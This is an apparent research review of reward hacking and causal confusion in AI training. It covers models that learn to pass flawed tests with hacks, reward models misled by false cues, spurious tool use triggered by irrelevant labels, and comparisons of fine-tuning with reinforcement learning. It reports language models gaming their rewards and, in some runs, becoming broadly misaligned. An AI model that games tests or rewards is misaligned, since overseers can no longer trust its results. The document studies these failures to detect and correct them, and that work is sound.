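*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes what happens when reinforcement learning keeps rewarding answers that pass a test. Let p be the share of answers that the test accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Perfectly cloning the accepted answers raises p to 1 and leaves q unchanged for each kind of task, so accuracy can't fall on any of them. Reinforcement learning can also change q.

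Moya and colleagues show that q grows if the sum of two effects is positive. First, hacks influence each update in proportion to their share of the accepted answers. Second, a change that favors correct answers over rejected ones may favor hacks even more than correct answers, or may work against hacks.

In the simplest case, where each kind of answer to each kind of task has its own adjustable parameter, the condition reduces to q > ½. Hacks die out where they make up less than half of the accepted answers and take over where they make up more, as they do on the hard tasks in the example.

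| Outcome on 100 tasks | Correct | Hacks | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 45 | 15 | 40 |
| Perfect clone of the accepted programs | 62.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Reinforcement learning, continued indefinitely | 50 | 50 | 0 |

On the hard tasks alone, the share of correct programs rises from 10% to 25% with cloning and eventually falls to zero with reinforcement learning. Real networks use the same parameters for many tasks, so hacking could spread from hard tasks to easy ones with either method.

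Moya and colleagues also trained a language model against a flawed test, and its reward rose while its correctness fell. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) reports a similar result with GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The researchers trained a model in an environment with a loophole until it earned more reward than a model trained without one. By then it had learned to exploit the loophole but had lost its reasoning ability.

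Moya and colleagues prove that the record of passes and failures looks the same whether every accepted answer is correct or some are hacks, because the test does not distinguish the two. A developer who filters examples with the same test therefore cannot tell from the results whether any accepted examples are hacks. Moya and colleagues propose independently checking whether some of the accepted answers are correct and using the results to correct the training. In their experiments, this reduced hacks and increased correctness.

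### Cloning the hacks themselves

If the accepted examples contain hacks, a clone that learns to hack has learned what the examples show, rather than confusing a cue with a cause. *School of Reward Hacks* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) studied how far the habit spreads by fine-tuning models on toy conversations in which an assistant hacks its reward. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which reuses the tasks from these conversations as a test, reports 1,073 tasks of 35 types and says that only 100 of the tasks involve programming.

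The habit carried over to tasks outside the training data, including more realistic ones and ones with more serious hacks, according to a summary in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*. Only some of the models also became misaligned in other ways.

Results are similarly mixed when models discover the hacks through reinforcement learning. The same summary describes a 2026 study by Black and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, who trained four open models with 7 to 120 billion parameters on programming tasks. The models hacked consistently, but broader misalignment appeared only in some models and runs. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), however, found that learning to hack increased average misalignment across four or five runs per condition, and that inoculation prompting made the increase smaller.

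Even the few hacks that a filter misses, as in *Countdown-Code*, may matter more if reinforcement learning follows. Moya and colleagues cite Khalifa and colleagues (2026), who found that reinforcement learning can amplify hacking that a model learned in earlier fine-tuning. One likely reason is that a model already inclined to hack produces more hacks that reinforcement learning can reward.

### Causal confusion in a learned reward

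Where no test exists, developers often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers or robot runs a person would prefer. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores the model gives to runs A and B, the usual formula is

P(B preferred to A) = exp(r(B)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. A reward model therefore learns, in effect, to imitate the rater, and it can make the same mistake as a driving policy trained by imitation by relying on a feature that is only correlated with what the rater cares about.

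*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is the first systematic study of this problem. In its three simulated tasks, a robot arm reaches for a target, feeds a person with a spoon or scratches an itch. A known true reward decided every comparison, so the comparisons contained no human error. The researchers produced runs of varying quality by adding random actions to an expert policy, then trained a reward model on 52,326 comparisons. That is the number of pairs that 324 runs can form, so the data were less varied than they may seem.

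They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

| | Reaching | Feeding | Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's accuracy on new comparisons | 96.6% | 97.6% | 92.8% |
| Learned reward, policy trained on it | 45.0 | 277.2 | 16.6 |
| Learned reward, policy trained on true reward | 3.4 | 124.0 | 10.3 |
| True reward, policy trained on learned reward | −42.7 | −27.4 | −47.2 |
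| True reward, policy trained on true reward | −5.6 | 128.9 | 248.4 |
| Success, policy trained on learned reward | 10.0% | 60.3% | 1.3% |
| Success, policy trained on true reward | 82.7% | 99.0% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward ranks the two policies in the opposite order to the true reward. In these cases of causal confusion, the two rewards therefore also meet the formal definition of a hackable pair, and training did produce the reversal.

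In the feeding task, the spoon nearly always approached the mouth from the front. Let x be its distance from the mouth in centimeters, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. When x is positive, the rewards −x and −|x| are identical. If the spoon is 20 cm behind the mouth, the correct reward, −|x|, is −20, but −x is +20, which is higher than the reward of 0 for a spoon at the mouth. Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward favored moving the spoon toward the head and even behind it.

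A cloned policy that relies on the bowl instead of the cup goes wrong only when the bowl is somewhere else, but training on a confused reward pushes a policy toward the situations in which the reward is wrong. In the reaching task, fast joint movement went with slightly higher rewards in the training runs. Suppose the reward model gives 0.01 points per unit of speed. At the ordinary speed of 5 units, this adds only 0.05 points and changes few comparisons, but a policy that reaches 500 units gains 5 points. The trained arm folded up and spun very fast without reaching for the target.

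A reward model's accuracy on new comparisons is therefore a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be. Some reward models with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had been trained on fewer comparisons. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds greatly improved the reaching policy. It did not help with feeding, because the spoon's position is relevant and the model had only learned the wrong relationship between that position and the reward. Tien and colleagues also tried penalizing the policy for straying from the situations in the training data, but performance got even worse because the policy could exploit the penalty as well.

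Hidden causes can also damage learned rewards. In a separate feeding experiment, the policy succeeded 97.3% of the time when the reward model could observe the food, but only 4.0% when the reward model could not. In the second case, the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food, so the missing information had damaged the reward model, not the policy's ability to do the task.

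### Finding the false cue in a reward

More comparisons help if they separate the cue from the aim. Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, built simple grid worlds to test this. In some of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples as it moves and becomes calm when it stops. If the training runs go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water predicts success, and a learned reward that relies on this cue will be high wherever the agent stands still. Comparing a run that stops at the goal with one that stops elsewhere would correct the mistake.

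Their method selects the comparisons that should most reduce the reward model's uncertainty, and sorts the runs into a single ranking so that each answer also determines the order of other pairs. In a task where the agent has to cross a row of lava, the average return was 17.65, compared with 8.70 for ordinary comparisons. The average return was higher in all six tasks, though every method did poorly in one. Because there were only five runs per task, Chen and colleagues call the statistical evidence "not particularly strong".

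Recent work on language models looks for false cues directly. *DynaCF* (2026) rewrites the preferred answer in a pair to neutralize its formatting, length or tone while keeping the content, then measures how much the reward model's preference changes and whether it flips. *HARVE* (2026) collects 1,203 pairs of a good answer and a hacked one, such as an answer that cites invented authorities or has errors masked by polished writing. It uses pairs in which the reward model preferred the hacked answer to find the directions in the model's internal activity associated with such mistakes, then removes those directions from the final score calculation.

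When the trained language model is available but its reward is not, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, reconstruct a reward by training a network to distinguish the model's answers from those it gave before reward training. They then split the reconstructed score into many small features and flag those that contribute unusually strongly to known hacked answers. They report a correlation of at least 0.89 with the original reward and more than 90% precision in identifying hacking features. However, the method needs examples of the hack to start with, and they tested it on three kinds of hack that were already known, including excessive length and overcautious refusals.

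### When a label triggers a needless search

A policy can learn to rely on a false cue even when the reward judges final answers correctly. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which benefit from a search, and 500 math problems, which benefit from code. In each run, they added an irrelevant piece of text to all the factual questions and left the math problems unchanged. They then tested the model on math problems with and without the added text.

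| Text added to factual questions in training | Search rate on GSM8K without the text | Search rate on GSM8K with the text | Increase on GSM8K, in points | Increase on DeepMath, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label that looks like a web-index entry | 0.9% | 40.1% | 39.2 | 19.9 |
| Tag with the word "reference" | 1.2% | 21.3% | 20.1 | 7.7 |
| Instruction to mark the final answer with tags | 0.0% | 9.5% | 9.5 | 21.7 |

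The training problems came from DeepMath, while GSM8K is a separate set of school-level word problems. A model trained without any added text searched at most 1.8 points more often when the text appeared.

During training, "search when the label is there" and "search when the question is factual" worked equally well, just as the bowl and the cup did for the robot. The model was not gaming its reward, because searching the web for a math problem did not increase that reward. On GSM8K, the model trained with the web-index label answered 83.0% of problems correctly with the label and 84.4% without it, so checking only the final answers would barely reveal the extra searches.

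When Yang and colleagues instead added code-related text to the math problems, such as the first line of a Python script, the model did not learn to run needless code on factual questions. The largest increase was 5.2 points, on questions from the training source, but training without the added text produced a 4.1-point increase on the same questions.

They attribute the difference to what the model had learned to do. Over 30 training steps, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on math stayed between 45% and 50%. A plausible mechanism is that GRPO strengthens whatever distinguishes better answers from worse ones. If searching produced better answers, training would strengthen the habit of searching when the label was present. If running code made little difference to the math scores, there would be no comparable habit for the code-related text to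 trigger.

The type of text could also have explained the result, so Yang and colleagues swapped the two types. Adding code-related text to factual questions raised needless searches by at most 3.5 points, and adding search-related text to math problems did not lead to needless code. The shortcut therefore seems to require both a tool the model has learned to use and a cue that suggests that tool. But the study compares only one tool the model learned to use with one it did not, and each condition had a single training run.

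The effect also required a strong correlation. With the instruction to mark the final answer, the increase on DeepMath was 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with that instruction were factual questions, and zero when 70% were. To fix this, the researchers had another language model judge whether each tool call was necessary and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. Searches on math problems fell to 0.3% or less, with or without the added text.

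### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning side by side

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) offer a more direct comparison in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model on an artificial language in which they could check every step. For example, one rule might shorten "ae" to "c" and another might shorten "bc" to "a". The task was to reduce a long string to a single letter, and the reward depended only on the output format and the final letter. To finish in the available space, the model needed shortcuts. Going directly from "bae" to "a" is valid because it combines the two rules, but the model could also invent steps that no combination of rules allows.

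One version used GRPO, and the other used *rejection fine-tuning*, which repeatedly clones the model's own successful answers. Rejection fine-tuning improved the model faster at first but then leveled off, while GRPO kept improving it, especially on the hardest problems. Most of the shortcuts the model used after rejection fine-tuning were invalid, but with GRPO it increasingly used valid ones.

Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how each method handles failures. Suppose 4 of 16 answers succeed, and an invalid step appears in 1 of the 4 successes and 9 of the 12 failures. Rejection fine-tuning discards the failures and trains the model to copy the successful answers, including the one with the invalid step. GRPO also uses the failures, and it makes the step less likely because the step appears in 75% of them but only 25% of the successes.

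The same comparison also reinforces a real exploit. In the earlier example with 100 programs, hacks make up 25% of passing programs and none of the failing ones, so GRPO makes hacking more likely. Reinforcement learning can therefore remove a spurious step that happens to accompany success while strengthening a hack that causes programs to pass.

Broader comparisons have not settled whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL) generalizes better. Chu and colleagues (2025) coined the slogan "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes." According to *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they trained an 11-billion-parameter model on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. With SFT, the model did well on familiar versions of the tasks and poorly on new ones, while with RL, what it learned carried over to new rules and new images.

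*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) and *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) both report that, with suitable training data, fine-tuning can generalize as well as reinforcement learning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) notes that Chu and colleagues used no long chains of thought and that other comparisons used only brief training. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) points out that GRPO learns nothing from a prompt if the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. It therefore effectively trains on prompts of medium difficulty, and some of its advantage over fine-tuning may come from that selection.

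A short run can also make reinforcement learning look worse than it is. In a pilot experiment in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), one pass of training on correct answers raised a model's average score on hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, raised it only to 0.314. The paper says 15 steps are too few.

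These studies mostly test performance on new tasks, which can fall for reasons other than a shortcut. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (*Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, 2025) varied the spurious correlation from 10% to 90%. They compared supervised fine-tuning with DPO and KTO, two methods that learn from preferences, on mathematics, instruction following and questions about documents. Stronger correlations often lowered performance, but no method was best throughout. They did not test reinforcement learning from a model's own attempts, and Yang and colleagues did not train a model to imitate demonstrations containing their cues. Running imitation learning and reinforcement learning on the same questions with the same cues would show more directly which one learns the shortcut more readily.
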